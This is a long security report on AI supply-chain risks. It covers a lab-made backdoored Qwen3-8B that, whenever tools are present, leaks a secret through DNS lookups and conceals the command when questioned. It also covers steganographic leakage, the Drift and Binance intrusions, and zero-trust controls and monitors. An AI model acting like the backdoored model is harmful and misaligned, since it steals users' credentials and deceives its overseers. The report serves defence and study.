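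Even a model's ordinary answers can carry a secret to an attacker who can read them. Another experimental attack, TrojanStego, encoded 32 bits in a model's normal text with 87% accuracy. 32 bits hold only four eight-bit characters, so an attacker would need to see ten messages to get a 40-character key.

Haryati and Zychlinski of JFrog combined all three conditions in a laboratory. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for about three hours on one computer. Whenever the altered model could run commands, it began its first reply in a conversation with a command that read a secret from its environment and sent it out, then answered the user's question normally. In a plain chat without tools, it behaved normally, so someone who tested it only there would have approved it.

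The model sent the secret through DNS, the system that translates names, such as website names, into numerical addresses. When a company's DNS server receives a query for an unfamiliar name, it passes the query on until it reaches the server responsible for that name. The model put the secret into the names it looked up, so whoever ran the responsible server could read it in the server's logs. Many companies allow DNS lookups even in a restricted sandbox because much software needs them. In a sandbox that blocked all other traffic, the attack succeeded with five of the six tool-call formats tested.

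Telling the model not to run start-up commands made no difference in any of 20 trials. When the researchers asked it afterwards what it had run, its answers never disclosed the command. Microsoft's scanner would probably have trouble detecting this backdoor too, because the trigger is the presence of a tool and there is no phrase to reconstruct.

Haryati and Zychlinski's own conditions are that the attack works only if the assistant runs the first command without asking, a secret is within reach and lookups can reach the internet. Their claim that every download of such a model would be a compromise is broader than these conditions allow. If Ines used this model in manual mode, she would see an unexplained command in reply to a simple question. The model also looked for one secret whose name the researchers knew in advance.

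Marlow can stop the attack by removing any one of these conditions. When the researchers restricted lookups to a list of approved names, the model still ran its command but nothing reached the attacker. The refused lookups also stayed in the server's log as evidence. Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment would have left nothing to steal. Haryati and Zychlinski also describe a monitor that inspected each tool call before it ran. It caught every tested case of SilentCall, a date-triggered backdoor, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless calls.

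An attack through insecure code is slower, but it needs none of these permissions, and the model doesn't have to send anything. If a model writes a flaw into Marlow's invoicing program and nobody notices, the attacker can exploit it once Marlow starts using the program. The attacker still has to find out which companies used the code and be able to reach the finished program, and an ordinary code review may catch the flaw first.

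### No known intrusion from poisoned training

No organisation is publicly known to have been breached through poisoned training data, feedback or weights. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. No confirmed backdoor or breach of this kind appears to have become public between then and early December.

Two reports come closer. Verma and Patel briefly describe a 2023 case in which attackers distributed backdoored models through weaknesses in container registries, but they name no affected organisation and report no subsequent intrusion. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large models. It mentions harms including misinformation and disrupted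 markets, but no break-in at a company.

Attackers may have easier options than poisoning a model. The thieves who compromised LiteLLM were collecting credentials from customers within hours of publishing a malicious package. By contrast, it might take months for a developer to collect a poisoned web page as training data, and the page might then have no effect. Publishing an altered open model is quicker, but a model file that runs code when loaded gives more direct access and needs no trigger.

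The lack of known cases is still weak evidence that none has happened, because a learned backdoor could easily be mistaken for something else. Suppose Marlow finds that its assistant sent a credential to an outside address. Matsuoka points out that prompt injection, poisoned memory and a backdoor in the weights can all leave the same record of tool calls. To tell them apart, Marlow would need the exact model version and all the input it had received. It could then replay the request with different parts removed and compare the results with those from a clean model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, Marlow would have to ask the provider to do this.

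## Salesloft Drift and Binance: connected AI tools as a route to other systems

A backdoored model can do only what the software around it allows. Companies often give AI products broad permissions, because the products are more useful when they can look things up and act in other systems. An attacker who takes over those permissions doesn't have to alter or deceive the model. In August 2025 thieves used the permissions of Drift, an AI chat product, to copy records from the companies that had installed it. In October 2026 hackers used an internal AI tool to move through Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and nine days later they stole about $6.3 billion.

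### How a connected product keeps its access

Suppose Marlow puts an AI chat agent on its website to answer questions about shipments. The agent has to look up customer records, which Marlow keeps with a different supplier. To connect the two services, a Marlow administrator logs in to the records service and approves a list of permissions. The records service then issues credentials to the chat agent's vendor, usually under a standard called OAuth. These include an access token, which may last an hour, and a refresh token, which the vendor's software exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

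The permissions last until someone revokes them, and nobody at Marlow has to log in again. The administrator's password and second login factor protected only the approval step. If a thief copies the tokens from the vendor's servers and uses them, the requests will look like the chat agent's.

AI products also tend to get broad permissions. Customers can ask a chat agent almost anything, so the administrator may let it read every record, whereas a delivery booking form needs only the same few fields every time.

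A company's own AI tools can hold standing permissions too. An assistant that helps Marlow's engineers diagnose faults might have an account on all their machines. An intruder on one engineer's computer could then ask the assistant to do something on a colleague's machine that the engineer wasn't allowed to do. Even if the assistant understood the request perfectly, it would be a "confused deputy", meaning a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

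### Salesloft Drift: from the vendor's code to its customers' records

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Companies use Drift's chat agent to talk to visitors on their websites. Many had connected it to Salesforce, an online service where they keep records of customers, sales and support requests.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, traced the intrusion back to 22 March 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the vendor's page of security notices. Between March and June, the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code from several repositories, set up workflows and add a guest user. The guest user could have preserved the intruder's access even if Salesloft had closed the original way in. The intruder also searched for secrets and copied some that the company's programs received as settings.

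The intruder then got into Drift's account on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. The intruder may have used one of the secrets copied earlier to get into that account, but Salesloft has not confirmed this. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account either. Mandiant's final summary mentions GitHub access tokens without explaining how the intruder obtained them.

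The theft from customers lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, describes how the intruder counted the records of each kind in a customer's Salesforce account, then exported large amounts of data. The intruder then searched the data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and credentials for Snowflake, a data storage service. People sometimes paste these into support requests, so a stolen support record could give the intruder access to a system that had no connection to Drift.

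Drift's AI model played no part in this. The intruder's programs sent requests straight to Salesforce, which accepted them because the tokens were valid, so there was no prompt for a model to refuse. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI* correctly identifies the kind of product involved, but a chat window without AI would have exposed the same records if it had held the same tokens. Companies connected the product partly because of its AI.

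Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft also said that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, and blamed the compromised GitHub account. That may be true of the chat software, but it understates the role of the service as a whole, since the intruder took the customers' tokens from Drift's own cloud account.

### How many companies Drift exposed

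Neither Google's report nor Salesloft's notices give the number of affected organisations. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that only 22 had confirmed an impact by early September. The number that lost data is probably between the two, because the first figure may include companies that lost nothing and the second excludes any that did not disclose an impact.

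The security firm Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, which it said greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Secureworks, which Sophos owns, had removed Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the thefts. Sophos still replaced every secret related to Drift as a precaution.

Salesloft was too reassuring in its first notices, which said that the incident had not affected customers without a Salesforce connection. On 28 August, Google reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects to customers' mail, and had used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

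### What ended the access through Drift

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This ended Drift's access to every customer's Salesforce account at once, without waiting for hundreds of administrators to act. Google separately revoked the Drift Email tokens.

Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they had created themselves. Salesloft could not cancel these keys, so each customer had to revoke them at the service that issued them. Any passwords and cloud keys in the stolen support records also kept working until their owners found and replaced them. A company that only reconnected Drift with new tokens could have left the intruder a way into its other systems.

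Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, replaced its credentials and brought it back on 16 September. With Mandiant's help, it also stopped using personal access tokens and outside collaborators' accounts to access its GitHub repositories.

Customers could have made the stolen tokens harder to use by accepting them only from the published set of internet addresses that Drift's genuine traffic came from. Salesloft told customers to investigate any successful connection from other addresses. The intruder often connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, and the restriction would have blocked those requests. However, an intruder inside Drift's cloud account might have found a way to send requests from Drift's own addresses.

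Similar breaches have happened since. CryptoRank reports that Vercel, the company behind skills.sh, disclosed that attackers had compromised parts of its internal systems through a third-party AI tool.

### Binance: from a job interview to the signing service

Binance published its first detailed report on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. Binance calls the findings preliminary and says they will go through independent review. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes the report at length.

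In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. He used a search engine and ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were. He was targeted again in October.

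In September, someone claiming to be a project director contacted a different engineer through a real job-hunting site. People posing as an HR representative and the head of an invented company interviewed him. As a test, he had to download a code repository, which he did on his work computer. The code replaced a common Python tool with a malicious copy that ran commands and contacted the attackers' server. Binance's security software did not detect it.

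On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer from June, and the other to a software engineer who worked on wallets. On the first machine they found an access token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

Nine days later the attackers used credentials stolen from the first engineer to log in to the second engineer's computer. They deployed a container and ran a script that reached Binance's signing service, the internal system that authorises transfers. NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack* reports that five wallets sent 233 million units of the currency XRP to the attackers between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. Transfers of Bitcoin and several other currencies followed.

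Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals, as Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi pointed out in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), so the attackers did not need to steal the wallets' secret keys. Protecting a key does little good once an attacker controls software that is allowed to use it. Drift's tokens similarly gave access to Salesforce data without anyone's password.

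The attackers also used the signing service to give their own smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, ongoing partial control of one of Binance's wallets. Ethereum lets an account delegate some of its powers in this way. According to Fakti.bg, this allowed the attackers to keep moving funds after Binance had halted withdrawals. Unauthorised transfers continued until at least 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after the first, and Binance cancelled the delegation the next day.

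Binance says it has since closed the entry points and rebuilt or replaced the systems involved. The Block reports that Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance in record cryptocurrency* quotes an FBI statement that attributes the theft to North Korea under the name TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it.

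### What Binance has not disclosed about the AI tool

Binance has confirmed that the tool was internal and that on 20 October the attackers used it, together with the September engineer's computer, to take control of two more machines. It lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026) adds that Binance has rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls and is keeping some of its new security measures private.

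The company did not specify what the tool was or how it gave the attackers control of the laptops, as Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes. At least three explanations fit the published facts:

- The tool may have had permission to run commands on engineers' machines, and the attackers may simply have asked it to, using the September engineer's account.
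- The tool's software may have had a flaw, or may have stored credentials where the attackers could copy them.
- The attackers may have planted instructions or settings that took effect when the other two engineers used the tool.

Binance would need to narrow the tool's permissions in the first case and repair its software in the second. Prompt injection is possible only in the third, but the attackers might instead have used a setting that never reached the model. Another suspected North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had infected employees' computers this way through Claude Code settings, but Binance has published nothing that links the two methods.

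### How much AI contributed to the Binance theft

Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, thinks the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool for the attackers to use. In The Jerusalem Post's November article *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said "none of it required a model" about the other steps, which he lists as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

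Several news reports give AI a larger role in the attack than others do. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that the engineer downloaded a tampered AI tool in June, whereas Help Net Security and The Block describe a tampered Homebrew installer that he found while looking for an AI tool. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the internal tool, but the Binance statements it quotes don't mention one. ITPro and The National also write that the tool gave the attackers control of two engineers' wallets. Help Net Security and The Block describe control of the engineers' computers, which fits the later events better because the money left Binance's own wallets nine days later through the signing service.

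After the theft, Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao warned that AI can search code for flaws far more thoroughly than people could before, and that this puts every exchange and bank at risk (Asianet Newsable, *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier After Exchange’s Multibillion-Dollar*). He may be right about the general danger, but Binance has not said that the attackers used AI to find a flaw. The known steps in the attack relied on deceiving employees and using stolen credentials.

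Segal's account of the individual steps therefore matches the evidence best. He leaves out the Ethereum delegation, which Binance considers an advanced technique, but the delegation didn't require a model either. He can't know whether the internal tool's model mattered on 20 October, because Binance hasn't explained that step.

He is less convincing when he calls this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. The Nx malware had already raised it publicly more than a year earlier, when it hit over a thousand victims and used the coding assistants on many of their machines. The Binance attack differed in that Binance lost far more money and its tool apparently helped the attackers reach other machines instead of searching one they already controlled.

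The tool was still important in this attack because it led to the machine that held the deployment token, and the attackers used credentials from that machine on the day of the theft. It is unknown whether they could have reached the machine without the tool. Zhao, who no longer runs the company, wrote that public explanations simplify a long campaign against hundreds of employees and systems, so a fuller report could make the AI tool look more or less important.

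### Why the malicious interview task was hard to catch

Segal doubts that training would reliably help employees recognise a fake interview, because genuine interviews for programmers also involve downloading and running code. He recommends running such code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. If the engineer had done this in September, the malware would probably not have reached his work computer.

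An employee who suspects a problem also has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. If the engineer downloaded the repository in September, at least 20 days passed before the attackers used the AI tool, and an early report could have given Binance time to remove them.

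### Crossing between companies and moving within one

The Drift theft was a supply-chain attack in which tokens stored at one vendor gave the attackers access to many customers' accounts. Those customers could not see the months of activity in Salesloft's GitHub account, and the first traces in their own logs appeared when the exports began in August. Their most useful precautions would have been to give Drift less access, restrict where its tokens worked, or disconnect it when they no longer needed it, as Secureworks did.

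At Binance, only the June download clearly fits the definition of a supply-chain attack, and by Binance's account it gave the attackers information but no lasting access. The September assignment was a deception aimed at one person, and the attackers then used the internal AI tool to help them move laterally. Binance owned the computers and the AI tool and had already received one warning, so it had more chances than Drift's customers to notice the intruders. It also had more to clean up. Salesforce could cancel one product's tokens centrally, while Binance had to replace computers, revoke several engineers' credentials, rebuild its wallet system and cancel a permission on a public blockchain.

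The attackers at Binance used the AI tool itself, whereas the Drift intruder used only the product's credentials. Protecting the Binance tool's stored credentials might therefore not have been enough. If the tool could act on colleagues' machines for any engineer who asked, Binance could have blocked that step by limiting each request to that engineer's own permissions. If the attackers instead exploited a software flaw, that limit might have failed. Binance has not published enough to show which happened.

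## What zero implicit trust asks of an AI system

Binance might have blocked one step of the attack if its internal AI tool had given each request only the permissions of the engineer who made it. Zero trust applies that kind of check to every request in an organisation. Several researchers and government agencies want companies to extend it to the AI execution chain, so that no part of the system accepts a package, message or tool call just because of where it came from.

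### The US standard on zero trust

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the idea in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). Companies used to guard the edge of their networks and give broad access to anyone who had logged in, so an intruder who got past the edge could move laterally with little resistance. The standard compares this to an airport, where everyone beyond the security checkpoint is trusted. Zero trust makes the trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoints closer to whatever they protect.

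A checkpoint's policy decision point allows or refuses each request based on who is making it, from which device and for what. Its policy enforcement point then opens or closes the connection. If Marlow put its invoice database behind such a checkpoint, the checkpoint would verify a program's identity and its permission to read the data even if the program was already on the office network.

The standard lists seven principles as an ideal that an organisation may not fully achieve. The table shows one way to apply each principle to the coding assistant Ines uses.

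| Principle | What it could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect | Marlow protects the assistant's memory, skills and tool servers as well as the invoice database |
| Being on the company's network earns no trust | The assistant verifies the gateway's identity even though both are inside Marlow |
| Access lasts for one session and covers only the task | Permission to read the error log doesn't include permission to read customer records |
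| Decisions depend on current conditions | Marlow may allow a database query at the start of a task and refuse it after the assistant has read an unknown website |
| The company monitors the condition of its equipment and software | Marlow checks that the assistant's settings and tools are the versions it approved |
| Checks come before access and continue afterwards | The assistant has to ask again when it needs a new tool halfway through a task |
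| The company collects information and uses it to improve security | Marlow records what the assistant read before each tool call |

The standard covers software as well as people, but an agent creates a difficulty that an employee usually doesn't. Ines's own requests normally reflect what she wants, but a request from her assistant may reflect a sentence in a customer's ticket. The checkpoint would register only that the right assistant, on a healthy laptop, was requesting something within its permissions. In 2020, before companies had assistants like Marlow's, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick software agents that manage network security into doing something the attacker had no right to do. They considered it an open question how such agents should prove their identity.

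Marlow can't apply the same rules to its customers. The standard limits its principles to work inside an organisation or with its partners, because a company can't impose internal policies on the public. Marlow has to accept tickets from strangers, so it needs to control what the assistant can do after reading one.

### Who proposes it for AI

Yang and colleagues, whose survey explains how an agent assembles part of its supply chain while it works, make the most ambitious proposal. They want a "zero-trust" runtime (the software that carries out an agent's work) with three main parts:

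- A registry uses cryptographic checks to tie each tool's name to its provider. Without one, a model may choose a tool because the description sounds right, or invent a plausible name that an attacker has already registered.
- The runtime marks outside text as untrusted and tracks what it influences. If an affected request would send mail or publish code, the runtime blocks it until a person approves it or a cleaning step makes it safe.
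- A second model reviews each proposed tool call before it takes effect.

Yang and colleagues report no experiments with this design.

Governments have given more cautious advice. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The agencies want a central decision point to check an agent's identity and permissions at each request, and they refer organisations to NIST's standard. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly would probably keep agents away from customers' invoices, and certainly from the systems that control a cryptocurrency exchange's wallets.

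On 20 May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which also worked on the joint guidance, released *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, advice on the protocol that connects agents to tools. It tells organisations to place agents, models, tools and users in separate trust zones, and to treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if they have already vetted the tool. The NSA notes that authorisation is optional in the protocol, and that an approved server can often gain new capabilities without needing fresh approval.

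RAND, an American research organisation, lists zero trust among six principles for communication between agents in its *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026). The list, on the page *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, comes from a software consultancy called Auxiliobits. The definition of zero trust comes from CrowdStrike, which sells a zero-trust product. The page gives no evidence that this industry advice works for agents, so its support for zero trust is weaker than RAND's name might suggest.

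### Checking what the company installs

A company can't check components it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory. NSA recommends listing every MCP agent and tool with its version, patch history and known flaws, and regularly scanning the network for unapproved servers. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from a trusted register. An inventory can reveal a tool server that an employee or malware has quietly added, though a network scan could miss one that communicates only with an assistant on the same laptop. An inventory can't show whether a listed tool is malicious, and it can't include everything an agent will read, such as tickets that haven't been filed yet.

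Pinning works only if the installer checks what it downloads against the reviewed version's hash. The agents affected by Plugin4Shell didn't do this. For an MCP server, the company can make the same comparison for each tool's description and input format before every call. Neither check can detect a danger that the reviewer missed or a change to the code on a remote server.

A provenance attestation can expose a package that an attacker built outside the project's pipeline and published with a stolen access token, but not one built in that pipeline while an attacker controlled it, as happened at LiteLLM and TanStack.

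### Limiting what each agent can do

Many agents use an employee's account or share one account. The company then can't tell from its logs which agent acted, and closing the account stops every agent that uses it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity with its own keys. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, also recommends recording the task, the session and the person the agent is working for.

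A separate identity lets a checkpoint confirm which agent is making a request, but not why. In a hypothetical scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, so the attack takes longer to discover.

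Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage. OpenAI describes an arrangement in which the company's system creates a credential for the task, and the agent exchanges it for short-lived credentials that each work for one resource and action. Each system that receives a request checks the permissions again. One check at the start is not enough because, according to the joint guidance, an attacker who takes over a component can reuse an old decision to allow access. Broad permissions are common. NSA cites an MCP server for GitHub that received access to all of a user's repositories, so a malicious tool could copy private material into a public repository.

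A permission describes an action, but the same action can be right or wrong depending on the task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and discovers that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The supplier is approved and the price is within the agent's spending limit, so the payment system would accept a renewal. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The company has to exclude new contracts from the task's permissions in advance, or require a person to approve new commitments. Short expiry times don't stop malware that is already running, because it can use a credential as soon as the credential arrives.

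Isolation restricts the files, programs and network connections that a tool can reach, whatever credentials it finds. NSA recommends the restrictions built into operating systems, such as AppContainers on Windows and SELinux on Linux, and advises denying each server any access it doesn't need. Agents also shouldn't be able to write to the logs that record their actions. The operating system can enforce all this without understanding the task, but without that understanding it can't recognise a harmful action among the permitted ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to delete files and deletes an important database because of an injected prompt.

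Limits on outbound connections are meant to stop stolen data from leaving. The NSA suggests a filtering proxy, a server that all outgoing traffic has to pass through and that allows only listed addresses and request types. This would stop a tool that sends credentials to an attacker's own domain, but it wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent its copies through Postmark, a service its victims had to allow. The limits also have to cover DNS lookups, which JFrog's backdoored model used to get a secret out of an otherwise closed sandbox.

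### Controlling what untrusted text can trigger

Unlike the controls so far, taint tracking takes account of what the agent has read. The runtime labels each piece of outside text when it arrives, attaches the label to anything derived from it, and checks for labels before an action that could do harm. If Ines's assistant reads a customer's ticket and then tries to install a package, the label shows that the ticket may have influenced the command, and the runtime asks her before running it.

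Taint tracking can show that untrusted text might have influenced an action, but not whether it did or whether the influence was harmful. The assistant has to be influenced by a ticket to answer it. Labels are also hard to keep accurate inside a language model, because the model can rephrase a sentence so that no program could match it with the original. Yang and colleagues propose adding a permanent record of where each piece of data came from, but they list reliable tracking through a model as a problem for future research. The safe alternative is to label everything the model writes after reading untrusted text, but the assistant would then need Ines's approval for almost every significant action once it had opened a ticket.

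Approval means that a person must agree before the agent takes an action that would be difficult or impossible to reverse. ASD's ACSC and its partners want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting important records. They single out requests to delete logs, which they say should wait for a person's review. But the person can check only what the screen shows. Someone who approved an email sent through postmark-mcp would have seen the right recipient and no sign of the blind copy.

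Revocation limits how long a mistake lasts. When a company suspends an agent, OpenAI wants the company to stop issuing it credentials, end its tasks and sessions, warn every system that accepted its credentials, and then verify that the old access no longer works. Cline and LiteLLM both omitted the last step. MCP doesn't require credentials to expire, and the NSA notes that it doesn't specify how to revoke them either, so a company can't assume that its tool servers will reject revoked credentials. Revocation also can't retrieve data that an attacker has copied, or remove a hook or memory entry that the agent left behind.

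### One agent with standing access and with per-task access

Suppose Marlow has an agent that reads new messages in the shared billing mailbox every morning and drafts replies. The agent uses an outside company's tool to extract figures from attached invoices, and the tool turns out to be malicious. The tool's code can steal anything it can access, and its output can contain instructions to the agent.

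In the first version, an administrator gave the agent standing access to the mail of all 60 employees, with permission to send messages. The credentials are on the agent's machine, and the tool runs there under the same account, so it can copy them and send them to the attacker. The attacker can then read everybody's mail from anywhere, and can also ask other services for password resets and collect the reset messages.

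In the second version, Marlow's system creates a task each morning for the 30 or so new billing messages. A separate service holds a 15-minute credential for reading those messages and saving drafts. The service carries out the agent's requests without giving it the credential. The extraction tool runs in a sandbox without a network connection and receives one attachment at a time. Only an employee can send a draft.

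| | Standing access | Per-task access |
|---|---|---|
| Mail within the tool's own reach | All 60 employees' mail | One attachment at a time |
| Mail it could reach by steering the agent | All 60 employees' mail | The 30 new billing messages |
| Ways to get data out | Its own connection, or a message from the agent | Text in a draft that an employee sends |
| Access to other services | Through password-reset messages | None, unless a draft carries out a reset link from the billing mailbox |
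| After Marlow removes the tool | The stolen credentials work until someone revokes them | The attacker has no credential, but planted notes may remain in the agent's memory |

The malicious tool can still do damage in the second version. It could replace the bank account number on a supplier's invoice, and the agent would put the wrong number in a draft. Every technical check would pass, because the tool is approved, the agent is allowed to write drafts and the recipient is genuine. To catch the change, an employee would have to compare the number with Marlow's own records.

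OpenAI measures the remaining risk by an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can do without a decision from an independent person or system. Replacing this agent's standing access with per-task access reduces that effect from sending any employee's mail to a stranger to saving a misleading draft. OpenAI also warns that if the agent has already read sensitive messages, requiring approval before it sends anything doesn't undo that, so Marlow needs to limit both what the agent can read and what it can send.

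The second version takes more work to build and run. Somebody has to decide which messages each task needs, and will sometimes get it wrong. If a customer refers to an agreement from last month that the agent can't see, the agent must ask for another permission or write a worse reply.

### What the formal models prove

A formal model describes a system in mathematics precisely enough to prove things about it. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define four security properties for agents that use MCP. The simplest is tool integrity. It requires that whenever an agent calls a tool $t$, at any step $i$, the tool's definition is the one the user approved:

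$$\text{def}_i(t) = \text{def}_{\text{approved}}(t)$$

Acharya and Gupta prove that a program can detect whether a tool's definition has changed since it was approved by storing a hash of the definition at approval and comparing it with a fresh hash before every call. The proof assumes that nobody can find two definitions with the same hash. It also assumes that the approved definition is correct, so the check doesn't protect against a tool whose description was malicious from the start. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that the check would also miss a server that keeps its description but changes what its code does.

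Data confinement gives each item of data $d$ a security level $\ell(d)$ and each group of servers $D$ a level $\ell(D)$. Data may cross from one group to another only if

$$\ell(d) \sqsubseteq \ell(D)$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "may flow to", or if someone has explicitly authorised an exception. Under this rule, Marlow's assistant couldn't include a confidential customer record in a call to a public currency converter. Acharya and Gupta prove that a program can verify the property if the numbers of groups and levels are finite. Such a check needs correct labels, and they admit that nobody can yet follow data in detail through a language model. If the assistant reads the record and then asks the converter for the value of 100 euros, a strict system might block a harmless request because it can't tell whether the number came from the record.

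The third property limits an agent to permissions that it holds and that its current tools declare. Acharya and Gupta say this prevents attacks that combine harmless tools, but an agent with permission to read files and send mail could satisfy the property while mailing a secret file to an attacker. Preventing this requires a separate rule about which tools may follow one another, which their design also includes.

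The last property, context isolation, stops information from one server affecting requests to another without authorisation. Marlow's assistant learns from the ticket server which invoice is missing, then looks it up on the database server. Marlow would have to authorise that flow for the assistant to be useful, and a malicious ticket could then influence requests to the database in the same way.

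*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a program that works out how much access a skill needs to each kind of resource (none, read, write or full control) and compares this with what the skill declares. Bhardwaj proves that if the program reports a skill as safe, the skill can't use more access than it declared.

The proof covers only the behaviour that the model represents, and it assumes what Bhardwaj calls a perfect sandbox, one that nothing can escape. Classic proofs about communication protocols similarly assume that nobody can break the encryption. The theorem also doesn't establish that the declared access is reasonable. A malicious skill could declare that it reads files and connects to the internet, then use that access to steal credentials.

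Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 96.15%. It raised no false alarms, so that score means it caught 250 of the malicious skills and missed 20. Some of the malicious samples came from the ClawHavoc campaign, so the result may partly reflect how similar that campaign's skills were. Guo and colleagues found this problem when they tested other detectors.

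In these results, the program's analysis of how information flows through a skill found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. Bhardwaj reports this in the summary but still claims in the introduction that the combination detects attacks invisible to pattern matching. The finding is about inspecting skills before use, and it doesn't show that tracking untrusted text during a task would fail.

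### How much the controls stop, and what they cost

Acharya and Gupta checked 12 existing defences against 23 types of attack. By their count, no defence covered more than 34% of the types, and NIST's zero trust principles covered 30%. Their own design, MCPShield, combines permissions, signed tool records, information tracking and a monitor. They credit it with covering 21 of the 23 types, or 91%.

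MCPShield hasn't been built, so the 91% is the share of attack types the design is meant to address, not the share of attacks it would stop. The figure also makes the underlying theory look somewhat stronger than it is. Acharya and Gupta say that context isolation defends against memory poisoning, but they list memory poisoning as one of the two attack types MCPShield doesn't cover.

Some of the separate controls have been tested. MCP-Guard, which screens MCP traffic with fixed patterns, a trained classifier and then a language model, classified 89.63% of cases correctly. In the MCPSecBench benchmark, existing protections succeeded less than 30% of the time on average. These figures come from different tests and don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to rely on a single filter.

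A limit on outbound connections gave a clearer result in JFrog's experiment, where restricting DNS lookups kept the secret from leaving.

There is less evidence about how much legitimate work is lost. The monitor that JFrog described wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless tool calls, which sounds low. If errors were independent, though, a task with 20 calls would have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm:

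$$1 - (1 - 0.0173)^{20} \approx 0.30$$

Someone would have to handle each of those interruptions, or the agent would abandon the task. A company should therefore ask for the share of whole tasks that fail or stop, as well as the error rate for single calls.

Acharya and Gupta estimate that MCPShield would add 4 to 9 milliseconds to each tool call, which is very little compared with the 0.5 to 5 seconds they give as typical for a model's response. Their estimate leaves out slower controls. If the second model that Yang and colleagues propose took a typical response time on each call, it would add 10 to 100 seconds to a 20-call task, plus the cost of running it. A person's approval could take minutes or hours.

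### Objections and replies

A signature proves a file's origin but not its good behaviour, as critics of signing rightly point out. Signatures still prevent an outsider without access to the signing process from substituting a file, and they help investigators work out which process the attacker controlled. To check whether a tool works as described, Acharya and Gupta suggest rebuilding it from source and comparing the results, writing exact specifications and monitoring its behaviour, all of which are harder than checking a signature.

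Some components can't be usefully inspected, including tools that run on a supplier's server. A hash of a model's weights, one of the checks that RAND relays, confirms only that the file hasn't changed, so a model that was backdoored before it was hashed would pass. The NSA advises running an MCP server locally when it will handle private data. A company can assume that any model's weights might be bad and limit what the model can do, as in the mail example. This reduces the damage from theft but not from subtly wrong advice or insecure code, which people would still have to check for.

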